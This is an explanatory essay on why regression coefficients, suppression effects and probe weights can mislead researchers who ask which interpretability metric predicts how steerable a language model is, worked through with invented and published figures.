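# Regression Coefficients as Evidence of Which Interpretability Metric Predicts Model Behaviour

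## What does a regression coefficient say about a metric?

Multiple regression fits one quantity, the outcome, as a weighted sum of several others, the predictors. The weights are the regression coefficients. In research on the interpretability of neural networks, the predictors are often metrics, which are numbers that researchers compute from a model's internals or its scores on an evaluation, and the outcome is usually some behaviour of the model. Researchers use the coefficients to judge which metric predicts that behaviour, but they can easily misread them because the metrics tend to correlate with one another.

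Much of the recent work concerns steering, which means changing a language model's output by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. Researchers usually compute this vector by taking the average activations on texts that show the desired behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and use its weights as the vector.

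Neither recipe is dependable. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and a range of steering strengths. Depending on the model and the recipe, only 11 to 23 per cent of the attempts produced a coherent answer that showed the concept. Steering too weakly leaves the concept out, steering too strongly makes the answer incoherent, and the right strength varies by concept. Finding it means generating and judging full responses at one strength after another, so a metric that predicted steerability would save a lot of computation.

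### Four metrics and one outcome

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for such a metric. They built steering vectors from 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, at different layers of six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each multiple-choice question, they took the gap between the model's score for the desired answer and its score for the undesired one. They averaged this gap over the questions and recorded how the average changed as they scaled the vector up. Their outcome, steerability, is the slope of the average gap against the vector's scale. They computed four metrics on one half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

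The table gives the range of correlations across the six models. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Both are zero-order here, meaning that each relates one metric to the outcome without holding anything else constant.

| Metric | What it measures | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
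| Signal-to-noise ratio | Squared length of the steering vector, divided by the scatter of activations within the two groups | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Mean alignment | Average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of texts | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | How few dimensions suffice to keep the two groups linearly separable | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
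| Intrinsic dimension | Roughly, the number of directions in which the pair differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai name the signal-to-noise ratio as the best predictor. It leads on Pearson correlation in five of the six models, but mean alignment leads on Spearman correlation in all six by small margins, so the two are nearly tied.

Many other metrics may also predict how well steering works. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviour datasets on one Llama 2 model and found that steering is more reliable where the pair differences agree in direction and where the two groups lie further apart along the steering vector. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied a model's own output layer to its intermediate activations and measured how often it ranked the correct next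 word first. The highest accuracy at any layer had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect, across 24 concept families on five models. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared several geometric metrics as predictors of a probe's loss of accuracy under steering, using 35 to 69 embedding models.

Many metrics each correlate with steerability, and probably with each other, so the obvious next step is to put them all into one regression and see which coefficients stay large.

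### From correlations to coefficients

Metrics come in different units, so researchers usually standardize them first by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardized coefficient, written β, is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a metric increases by one standard deviation and the other metrics stay fixed. Ordinary least squares fits the coefficients by minimizing the sum of squared prediction errors. R-squared is the share of the outcome's variance that the fitted regression accounts for.

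With a single predictor, β equals the correlation r. The same holds for several predictors that do not correlate with each other, and R-squared is then the sum of the squared correlations. When the predictors correlate with each other, β and r differ. Nickerson and Brown (2019) give an example in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*. Two predictors correlate with an outcome at 0.44 and 0.33. If they are uncorrelated with each other, their coefficients are also 0.44 and 0.33. If they correlate with each other at 0.60, the coefficients become 0.38 and 0.10. The second predictor's coefficient falls by more than two thirds, although its correlation with the outcome is still 0.33.

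Kraha and colleagues, in *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012), describe a β as the credit a predictor receives within one equation. A predictor with a large correlation can end up with a β near zero because the credit has gone to another predictor. Adding or dropping a metric therefore changes how the credit is divided. Standardizing doesn't prevent this, because it only removes the units. *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* quotes an older verdict that none of the usual claims for standardized coefficients, including that they rank predictors by importance, is "unconditionally true".

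### What "held fixed" means

The phrase "while the other metrics stay fixed" suggests an experiment in which somebody held them. Nobody did. What least squares computes instead is the subject of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a result that goes back to the statistician Udny Yule in 1907 and carries the names of three later econometricians. The theorem gives a second route to the coefficient of any metric B, in two steps:

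1. Regress B on all the other metrics and keep the residual, which is the part of B that they do not linearly predict.
2. Regress the outcome on that residual.

The slope from the second step exactly equals B's coefficient in the full regression. In his textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), Peng Ding contrasts this algebraic meaning with the customary reading, "with other conditions remaining the same". Ding also notes in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) that the result is pure linear algebra and needs no probabilistic assumptions about where the data came from. It therefore holds in every dataset, including those where a causal reading of the coefficient would make no sense.

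The other predictors need to be removed only from the metric. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that removing them from the outcome as well gives the same slope. Correlating the two residuals gives a partial correlation, which has the same sign as the coefficient but a different scale. Bhattarai and Alhanai used this procedure to control for layer. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Pearson correlation between intrinsic dimension and steerability fell from 0.21 to 0.01 when they did so.

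For two standardized metrics A and B and an outcome y, the steps fit on a few lines. Regressing B on A gives a slope of $r_{AB}$, so the residual is $B - r_{AB}A$. The variance of this residual is $1 - r_{AB}^2$, and its covariance with the outcome is $r_{yB} - r_{yA}r_{AB}$. The slope is the second quantity divided by the first:

$$\beta_B = \frac{r_{yB} - r_{yA}\,r_{AB}}{1 - r_{AB}^2}$$

Swapping A and B gives $\beta_A$.

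Now take some invented numbers. A researcher has metrics A and B for a large set of concepts, and steerability as the outcome. A correlates with steerability at 0.60, B correlates with it at 0.40, and the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.80. Then

$$\beta_A = \frac{0.60 - 0.40 \times 0.80}{1 - 0.64} = \frac{0.28}{0.36} = 0.78$$

$$\beta_B = \frac{0.40 - 0.60 \times 0.80}{1 - 0.64} = \frac{-0.08}{0.36} = -0.22$$

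and R-squared is $0.78 \times 0.60 - 0.22 \times 0.40 = 0.378$, using unrounded coefficients.

Concepts with a high B steer better than average, yet B's coefficient is negative. If B were related to steerability only through its overlap with A, its correlation with steerability would be 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The actual correlation is 0.40, so the numerator is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, and dividing it by the residual variance of 0.36 gives a coefficient of −0.22. This means that among concepts with the same A, those with a higher B have a lower predicted steerability. Statisticians call this pattern suppression.

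The residual itself can be hard to interpret. Crutzen and Peters (2023), in *The regression trap*, discuss psychology questionnaires for two kinds of motivation that partly ask about the same thing. Removing one from the other, they argue, leaves something other than what the questionnaire measured. The same concern applies to steering metrics. The signal-to-noise ratio and mean alignment both contain the steering vector in their formulas, but they treat scatter differently. The signal-to-noise ratio counts all the variation within each group, including variation from the prompts, which both texts of a pair share, whereas mean alignment uses only differences within pairs, where the shared variation cancels. So if two datasets have the same signal-to-noise ratio and one has higher alignment, more of that one's scatter probably comes from its prompts. In a regression that contains both metrics,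 the coefficient for alignment would mostly reflect this difference in the source of the scatter, which few people have in mind when they ask whether alignment matters.

### Three meanings of "matters"

*Variable Importance Measures Suggest Paramount Influence of Human Economics on Alien‐Species Introductions*, an ecology study, notes that variable importance has no universal definition. Asking how important an interpretability metric is can mean asking at least three different questions, which can have different answers in the same data.

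A researcher who can compute only one metric wants the one that predicts best alone, which is the one with the strongest zero-order correlation. In the invented example, A accounts for 36 per cent of the variance by itself and B for 16 per cent. Regression coefficients are the wrong tool for this choice unless the metrics are uncorrelated, because they can get the order badly wrong. Crutzen and Peters cite a survey on ecstasy use in which the outcome was people's intention to take the drug. Perceived control over the behaviour had the weakest correlation with intention (0.34) but the largest coefficient (0.58). Attitude had a correlation of 0.75 and a coefficient of 0.44, and perceived norm had a correlation of 0.69 and a coefficient of 0.24.

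Someone who already has several metrics will care more about what another one adds. The natural measure is the rise in R-squared when the metric is added to the regression. This rise equals β² times the share of the metric's variance that the other metrics do not predict. For B it is 0.22² × 0.36, or about 0.018, and for A it is 0.218. With two metrics, that share is the same for both, so the metric with the larger coefficient always adds more. With three or more, the share varies between metrics, and the ranking by coefficient can differ from the ranking by contribution.

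Even the increment depends on what was there first. As *A Comparison of Frequency- and Agreement-Based Response Formats* notes about questionnaires for burnout, this kind of analysis credits everything that two measures share to the one that entered earlier. (Dominance analysis averages over the possible sets of earlier predictors.)

A metric can do well on the first question and fail the second. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sparse combination of learned features, many of which people can label. For each feature, they found the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, then tried to predict that strength from three metrics. Two of the metrics measure how close the feature is to its neighbours: its cosine similarity with the nearest one, and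 its average cosine similarity with the nearest 50. In their strongest condition, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, these two metrics had Spearman correlations of −0.49 and −0.55 with the required strength, so features with closer neighbours tended to need weaker steering.

They also fitted all three metrics jointly, using a regression that shrinks the coefficients, and scored it on held-out features. R-squared was 0.025. It rose to 0.053 without the nearest-neighbour metric and fell to −0.028, worse than always guessing the mean, without the 50-neighbour average. These values are too close to zero to support much of a ranking. Still, removing the nearest-neighbour metric also raised the score in all three conditions that Khan and colleagues report for the smaller Gemma model, as one would expect if that metric added little information beyond the average.

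The third question is whether the behaviour would change if somebody changed the metric. Here the data alone do not fix the answer. Suppose all effects are linear. The invented correlations then fit each of these accounts:

| What produces the correlations | Effect on steerability of raising B by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| B raises A, and both act on steerability | 0.80 × 0.78 − 0.22 = +0.40 |
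| A raises B, and both act on steerability | −0.22 |
| Neither acts on steerability; unmeasured properties of the concepts drive everything | 0 |

The regression output is identical in all three rows, but the second is the only one where β equals the effect of changing B. To interpret β as this effect, a researcher has to assume that the regression includes every common cause of B and the outcome, that none of the other metrics is a consequence of B, and that the relations are linear. *Regression and Causality* (2020) states that, in general, coefficients can serve as explanations only within a causal framework, with a structural model, a defined target quantity and a check of the assumptions. A regression without such a framework may still predict well. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, found that many disciplines take explanatory power as a sign of predictive power, and argued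 for treating the two as separate goals.

Crutzen and Peters advise people who design interventions to compare zero-order correlations instead, because overlap between predictors does not distort them. This advice is sound for the first question, but for the third it only replaces one assumption with another. B's correlation of 0.40 matches its effect in the first row of the table but has the opposite sign to its effect in the second, and in the third row B has no effect.

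Steering research has this problem too. Researchers intervene on the activations for every concept, but they don't intervene on the metric, so the evidence about why one concept steers better than another still comes from comparing concepts as they are. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that an unknown third variable could be driving their own correlations. It also isn't clear what changing a metric would mean. A researcher could raise a signal-to-noise ratio by choosing more uniform prompts, or by picking a layer where the two groups lie further apart, and there is no reason to expect both changes to have the same effect on steerability.

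## Why can a useful metric receive a negative coefficient?

In the invented example, metric B correlates with steerability at 0.40 but receives a coefficient of −0.22. This result is correct and does not require unusual data. With two metrics, three correlations determine whether a coefficient changes sign, so a researcher can check for this before fitting the regression.

### The flip condition

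Suppose both metrics correlate positively with the outcome and A has the stronger correlation. In the two-predictor formula for $\beta_B$, the denominator $1 - r_{AB}^2$ is positive, so the numerator $r_{yB} - r_{yA}r_{AB}$ sets the sign. Dividing by $r_{yA}$ shows that the coefficient is negative when

$$r_{AB} > \frac{r_{yB}}{r_{yA}}$$

In the example, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. The metrics correlate at 0.80, which exceeds this ratio, so B's coefficient is negative. A's coefficient cannot be negative, because $r_{AB}$ would have to exceed 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. If the two metrics predicted equally well, the threshold would be 1 and neither coefficient could be negative.

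A metric can correlate strongly with the outcome and still receive a negative coefficient. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) presents a program that simulates datasets with chosen correlations. In one dataset, the two predictors correlate with the outcome at 0.90 and 0.80, and with each other at 0.98. The ratio of the outcome correlations (0.80/0.90, or 0.89) is below 0.98, so the weaker predictor gets a negative coefficient, −2.21. The stronger predictor's coefficient is 3.07, and R-squared is 0.997.

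Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, showed the full range of cases by fixing each predictor's correlation with the outcome and varying the correlation between the predictors, $r_{AB}$. The table follows the same approach, with the outcome correlations fixed at 0.60 and 0.40. Because the three correlations constrain one another, these values limit $r_{AB}$ to between −0.49 and 0.97.

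| $r_{AB}$ | $\beta_A$ | $\beta_B$ | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 2.26 | −1.74 | 0.66 |

At the threshold of 0.67, B's coefficient is zero and R-squared is at its lowest, 0.36, which is what A achieves alone. Above the threshold, B's coefficient is negative and A's coefficient is larger than A's own correlation with the outcome. Both changes begin at the same point, so when the metrics correlate positively with each other and one has a coefficient larger than its own correlation with the outcome, the other's coefficient has changed sign. When they correlate negatively, as in the first row, a coefficient can exceed the correlation without a sign change. R-squared also rises again above the threshold, and once $r_{AB}$ passes 0.92 it is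 higher than it would be if the metrics were uncorrelated.

Geometrically, each standardized variable can be drawn as an arrow, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their correlation. Christensen points out in *Comment by Christensen and Reply* that the fitted values are then the perpendicular projection of the outcome onto the space that the predictors span, which for two predictors is a plane. If the projection falls between the arrows for A and B, both coefficients are positive. In the example, A and B are 37 degrees apart and the projection falls 13 degrees beyond A, on the side away from B. Reaching it requires going forwards along A and then backwards along B, so B's coefficient is negative.

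With three or more metrics, checking them in pairs can miss a negative coefficient. Suppose metrics C and D are uncorrelated with each other, metric E correlates with each of them at 0.60, and all three correlate with steerability at 0.50. In a regression with only C or only D, E's coefficient is positive, because it could turn negative only if the two metrics' correlation exceeded 1. With both C and D present, E's overlap with them implies a correlation with steerability of 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60. The actual correlation is only 0.50, so E's coefficient is −0.36, even though E alone predicts steerability as well as C or D alone.

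The inequality also has to change when the two metrics correlate with the outcome in opposite directions. If A's correlation is 0.60 and B's is −0.40, the ratio is −0.67. Nearly every possible $r_{AB}$ exceeds that, yet B usually keeps its negative sign. Multiplying B by −1 makes both correlations positive, so the rule can be applied to the reversed metric. For the original B, this means the coefficient flips to positive when $r_{AB}$ is below −0.67. In general, the weaker metric's coefficient flips sign when $r_{AB}$ has the same sign as $r_{yA}r_{yB}$ and its absolute value exceeds that of the ratio of the weaker outcome correlation to the stronger. Nazifi and Fadishei also give a shorthand that compares only the absolute values, which is too loose. With outcome correlations of 0.30 and 0.10 and an $r_{AB}$ of −0.50, its condition is met, but the weaker metric's coefficient stays positive,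 at 0.33.

### Classical, negative and cooperative suppression

The sign flip is one of three kinds of suppression. In 1941, the psychologist Paul Horst introduced the term "suppressor variable" for a predictor that does not correlate with the outcome, does correlate with another predictor, and raises the explained variance when added. This is now called classical suppression. Suppose A correlates with the outcome at 0.60, B at zero, and the two with each other at 0.80. A alone accounts for 36 per cent of the variance, but A and B together account for all of it, with coefficients of 1.67 and −1.33. B helps because it measures the part of A that is unrelated to the outcome, and the regression subtracts that part.

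Richard Darlington extended the idea in 1968 to predictors that correlate positively with the outcome but still receive a negative weight. This is called negative suppression (or net suppression in some textbooks), and A and B in the running example are a case of it. The mechanism is the same as in the classical case, except that B also carries some information about the outcome. Subtracting B improves the fit more than adding that information would, so B's coefficient is negative.

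In cooperative suppression, both coefficients are larger in magnitude than the metrics' correlations with the outcome, and neither changes sign. Anthony Conger called this pattern reciprocal suppression in 1974, as Nazifi and Fadishei do, while Jacob and Patricia Cohen's 1975 textbook called it cooperative. It occurs when two metrics correlate with the outcome in the same direction but negatively with each other, as in the first row of the table, or when they correlate with the outcome in opposite directions but positively with each other. In another of Nazifi and Fadishei's simulated datasets, two predictors each correlate with the outcome at about 0.07 and with each other at −0.98. Both coefficients are about 3.6, and R-squared is 0.49. A researcher who first discarded metrics that correlated weakly with the outcome would have excluded both predictors.

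None of these patterns guarantees that the added metric improves the fit more than chance would. *Suppression situations in multiple linear regression* (Shieh, 2006) shows that the conditions for suppression do not fully match the conditions for a significant partial F test, the usual test of whether an added predictor helps. In a small sample, a coefficient's change of sign may be due to noise.

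### A feature that carries no signal

Classical suppression has had the most attention in machine learning, because there it concerns what a model's weights mean. Stefan Haufe and colleagues set out the problem in 2014 in a paper on brain imaging, where researchers train linear models to predict something from many sensors and then look at which sensors have large weights. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, use the same small model with two features:

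$$x_1 = a_1 s + d_1 n, \qquad x_2 = d_2 n, \qquad y = s$$

Here $s$ is the signal to predict and $n$ is an independent distractor. The first feature mixes the two and the second contains only the distractor. The best linear model recovers $y$ perfectly with the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{a_1}, \qquad w_2 = -\frac{d_1}{a_1 d_2}$$

If $a_1 = 3$, $d_1 = 4$, $d_2 = 1$, and $s$ and $n$ each have a variance of 1, then $x_1 = 3s + 4n$ and $x_2 = n$, and the weights are 1/3 and −4/3. The weight on $x_2$, which contains no signal, is four times as large in magnitude as the weight on $x_1$. Standardizing the features changes the weights to 1.67 and −1.33, as in the classical example above, because the correlations are the same.

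Wilming and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. Suppose a disease raises some physiological marker, and the marker's normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that the model gives weight to sex might conclude that sex is a risk factor for the disease.

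Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output. (The activation here is that of the brain.) For all features at once, it is the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weight vector. In the numerical example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 25 & 4 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ -4/3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

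The distractor feature now gets zero, and the other gets 3, the amount of signal it contains.

However, this remedy adds no information to a regression of steerability on several metrics. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every predictor, so a metric's covariance with the fitted values equals its covariance with the outcome. With standardized variables, the pattern is therefore the list of zero-order correlations, which for A and B are the 0.60 and 0.40 the researcher started with. The pattern is more useful for interpreting a trained model, such as a probe.

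Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, asked which methods for explaining a model's predictions pass this test. They used a two-class version of the problem, in which the noise in the two features is correlated and only $x_1$ differs between the classes. They derived how much importance each method assigns to $x_2$ in the best possible classifier. The table shows some of their results.

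| Method | What it computes | Importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or gradient | Change in the output per unit of the feature | Not zero |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature | Not zero |
| Partial dependence | Average output as the feature varies and the others keep their usual distribution | Not zero |
| SHAP | The feature's share of a single prediction, averaged over orders of adding features | Not zero |
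| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted around one input | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change of input that reaches the decision boundary | Not zero |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | Zero |
| Marginal plot | Average output among cases with a given value of the feature | Zero |
| FIRM | How much that average varies across values of the feature | Zero |

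Looking only at the top-ranked features wouldn't help. In one of their settings, $x_2$ has a weight of about 0.9 and $x_1$ about 0.4.

Wilming and colleagues say the successful methods work because they use the correlations in the data, which methods that look only at the model ignore. This can't be the full explanation, because their own derivation shows that a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlations still gives $x_2$ a non-zero value. A Shapley division of R-squared averages a feature's contribution over the possible sets of other features. It gives $x_2$ zero if the researcher reuses the full model's weights for every set, but a non-zero value if the researcher refits the model for each set.

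The test also depends on Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance, which counts a feature only if it is statistically associated with the target. Permutation importance fails by that standard, but shuffling $x_2$ does make the classifier worse, so the method correctly shows what the classifier uses. The mistake is to take this as showing where the signal is. Their analysis is also limited to a linear problem with a suppressor that is completely unrelated to the target, and they don't expect that to hold for real suppressors.

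### Reading the weights of a linear probe

A linear probe has the same structure as Haufe's example, with thousands of features instead of two. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement is true. One coordinate of the activations reflects both truth and sentence length, and another reflects only length. A well-trained probe will put a large negative weight on the length coordinate. Somebody who lists the coordinates with the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the model stores truth in that coordinate.

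For one common type of probe, the link between weights and pattern is exact. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to the scatter within them. Braun gives the formula for its weights, which are proportional to

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the two groups and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying by $\Sigma_W$ undoes the inverse and leaves $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. So the activation pattern of this probe points along the difference of the group means, which is the usual steering vector.

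Probe weights and the difference of means, the two ways to build a steering vector, therefore suit different purposes. The weights are good for reading the property because they cancel the noise, but adding them to the activations also pushes the model along coordinates that are only there to cancel noise. In the invented probe, this would change the model's representation of sentence length more than that of truth. The difference of means avoids this problem when the two groups of texts have the same average length. If the true statements happen to be longer, the difference of means also includes length, and the activation pattern will not remove it.

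On the 36 behaviour datasets, Braun found no significant correlation between how well the groups separate along the difference of means and how well they separate along the discriminant direction. For the less steerable datasets, the groups could overlap heavily along the difference of means and not at all along the discriminant direction. This fits the distinction between reading and steering, but the evidence is weak because Braun fitted the discriminant to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and measured separation on those same activations. With more coordinates than examples, some direction will nearly always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the activations don't encode the property.

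### Distance and spread in steering studies

Suppression may also matter for a disagreement between two studies of steering. They tested versions of the intuitive idea that a behaviour is easier to steer when the activations with and without it lie further apart, and got different results.

Braun's measure of separation was the discriminability index d′. It projects all activations onto the line through the two group means and divides the distance between the means by the typical spread within a group:

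$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v^+ + v^-)}}$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of each group's projections. Across the 36 datasets, d′ correlated significantly with all three of Braun's measures of success: the dataset's steerability rank, the average effect of steering, and the share of test questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way, which ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which is based on the same work, shows that the two groups overlap along this line in the nine least steerable datasets and vary more than in the most steerable ones. The paper rescales every dataset so that its group means sit at −1 and 1, so this variation is spread relative to the distance between the means, which is what d′ measures.

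Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits and deception to punctuation habits and impressions of Marie Curie. They used the unscaled separation between positive and negative examples to predict the average score that a GPT-4.1 judge gave the steered answers for showing the trait. The regression slope was −0.055 and R-squared was 0.002. The Pearson correlation was −0.045 and the Spearman correlation was −0.122, and neither was significant. Separation was the only predictor, so controlling for other variables cannot have flipped the sign of the slope. The 95 per cent interval for the Pearson correlation runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong linear relation but not a modest one.

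Spread within the groups could produce such a contrast by acting as a suppressor. What follows is an illustration, not an established explanation of why the two studies disagree. Taking logarithms turns the division in d′ into a subtraction:

$$\log d' = \log(\text{distance}) - \log(\text{spread})$$

Now suppose that steerability depends only on d′, and that behaviours also differ in how strongly their activations vary overall, which scales distance and spread by the same factor. As in Haufe's model, log distance is then signal plus distractor, and log spread is the distractor alone. If signal and distractor are in the proportion 3 to 4, as before, log distance correlates with steerability at 0.60 and log spread is uncorrelated with it. A regression on both nevertheless predicts steerability perfectly, with a negative coefficient on log spread. A researcher who measured only distance would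 find a weaker relation than one who measured d′.

Dilution alone could reduce the correlation between log distance and steerability to 0.05 only if the distractor varied about twenty times as much as the signal. A correlation near zero arises more easily when spread grows with distance. If behaviours with twice the distance also have twice the spread on average, the ratio of distance to spread doesn't rise with distance, so distance alone barely predicts steerability. In that case spread correlates negatively with steerability, and distance is the classical suppressor.

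Bhattarai and Alhanai come closest to a real test. Their signal-to-noise ratio also divides distance by spread, but it squares the distance and counts scatter in all directions, not only along the steering vector. For the persona datasets, they correlated each part of the ratio separately with steerability, and the table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Model | Squared distance | Scatter | Ratio |
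|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | −0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

In the two Llama models, the ratio correlates strongly with steerability, although neither of its parts correlates much. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, is the model Bas and Novak used, and its correlation of −0.03 for distance is close to their −0.045. In the Qwen and Gemma models, distance alone correlates well with steerability, and in the smaller Qwen model it correlates better than the ratio does.

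The match on Llama 3.1 8B is weaker than it looks. The Spearman correlation for squared distance in that model is 0.49, so distance ranks the cases fairly well, and a few extreme values may be lowering the Pearson correlation. Bas and Novak found no such rank correlation. Bhattarai and Alhanai also pooled many layers, which can differ a lot in the overall size of their activations, whereas Bas and Novak worked at a single layer.

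The studies by Braun and by Bas and Novak differ in much more than the scaling. Braun measured how far steering changed the model's preference between two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak scored the trait in free text after steering, without subtracting its score before steering. They also found that the trait score rises with steering strength and then falls, so a longer vector could overshoot at strengths where a shorter one still works. They may not have measured distance in activation space, since one passage describes the separation as a difference in activations and another as a difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. Braun's data don't show that the scaling was necessary. The differences within pairs were longer in the more steerable datasets and cancelled less when averaged, so unscaled distance probably tracked steerability there as well.

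Regressing the trait score on log distance and log spread together, across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, could settle whether spread is the missing variable. This would require the spread of the activations for each behaviour. If spread is a suppressor, the coefficient on distance should become clearly positive and the coefficient on spread negative, and the two together should predict held-out behaviours better than distance alone.

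## Is a flipped sign an artefact or an answer to a different question?

A researcher who finds a flipped sign has to decide whether to trust the correlation or the coefficient. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) faced this choice in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, and they published enough numbers for others to check their decision. Their predictors are the frequency and predictability of phrases in a text corpus, not interpretability metrics, and their outcome is a probe's reading of a model's activations, not the model's behaviour. The same algebra applies to metrics of steerability.

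### A probe for "up"

Houghton and colleagues tested whether language models store common phrases such as "pick up" as single units. If they do, the activations at "up" in such a phrase should look less like those of the ordinary preposition. For each layer of a model, they trained a probe to distinguish "up" as a preposition from other words in the same sentences, using 1,000 examples of each. They then applied the probe to phrases made of a verb and "up" that they had kept out of its training. The outcome is the probe's score in logits, the log-odds that the word is the preposition. They count a lower score for frequent or predictable phrases as evidence that the model stores them as units.

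The study tested four text models. Three had 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained for the study on the 150 million tokens of the BabyLM corpus, and the fourth was OLMo-3 7B. The study also tested Whisper-small, a speech recogniser with an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the transcript.

Both predictors come from corpus counts. If $c$ is the number of times a phrase occurs and $w$ is the number of times its verb occurs without "up" after it, then

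$$\text{frequency} = \log c, \qquad \text{predictability} = \log\frac{c}{w}$$

Houghton and colleagues standardized both predictors and entered them in one regression, along with their interaction and a random intercept for each phrase (an offset that all sentences with that phrase share). For Whisper, they added the duration of the spoken "up". The regression is Bayesian, so each coefficient has a 95 per cent credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with 95 per cent probability given the model and data. They call an effect credible when this interval excludes zero.

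In all four text models, frequency and predictability both had credible negative coefficients at the final layer. In OLMo, the score fell by 1.00 logit per standard deviation of frequency and by 2.72 per standard deviation of predictability. The corresponding coefficients for Whisper's decoder were −0.18 and −0.70.

A low score might only mean that "up" has a different sense in these phrases. To check this, the researchers trained a second set of probes to recognise "up" inside longer words as well, such as "cup" and "puppy". For Whisper, the longer words had to contain the sound, as "couple" and "support" do. In this subword test on Whisper, the researchers also fitted each predictor without the other, still controlling for duration:

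| Part of Whisper | Predictor | Coefficient alone | Coefficient in the joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Frequency | −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.01) | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.22) |
| Decoder | Predictability | −0.40 (−0.48 to −0.31) | −0.78 (−0.95 to −0.60) |
| Encoder | Frequency | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) |
| Encoder | Predictability | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | −0.14 (−0.23 to −0.04) |

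In the decoder, frequency goes from −0.09 to 0.05.

### Reproducing the flip

The zero-order correlations with the decoder's score are −0.022 for frequency and −0.129 for predictability, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.306. The two-predictor formula then gives a standardized coefficient for frequency of

$$\frac{-0.022 - (-0.129)(0.306)}{1 - 0.306^2} = \frac{0.0175}{0.906} = 0.019$$

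Frequency's overlap with predictability would alone give it a correlation of −0.129 × 0.306 = −0.039 with the score. The actual correlation is weaker, so frequency's regression coefficient is positive.

The formula doesn't explain the other decoder coefficient. It takes predictability from −0.129 to −0.135, an increase in size of about 5 per cent, so −0.40 should become about −0.42, but the reported value is −0.78. The standard errors also roughly double between the two fits, although the overlap between the predictors should raise them by only about 5 per cent. Something besides the extra predictor has probably changed. Houghton and colleagues added the interaction and the random intercept one at a time and found that the sign of frequency's coefficient never changed, although its size shifted with the random intercept. The flip therefore doesn't depend on either term, but the two columns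 of the table may not be fully comparable.

### Why the VIF gave no warning

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much collinearity multiplies the sampling variance of a coefficient. Here it is 1.10, which nearly everyone would consider harmless. Houghton and colleagues first cite the low VIFs to suggest that the correlation between the predictors does little damage to either estimate, then explain in their appendix why these VIFs could not have revealed the sign flip.

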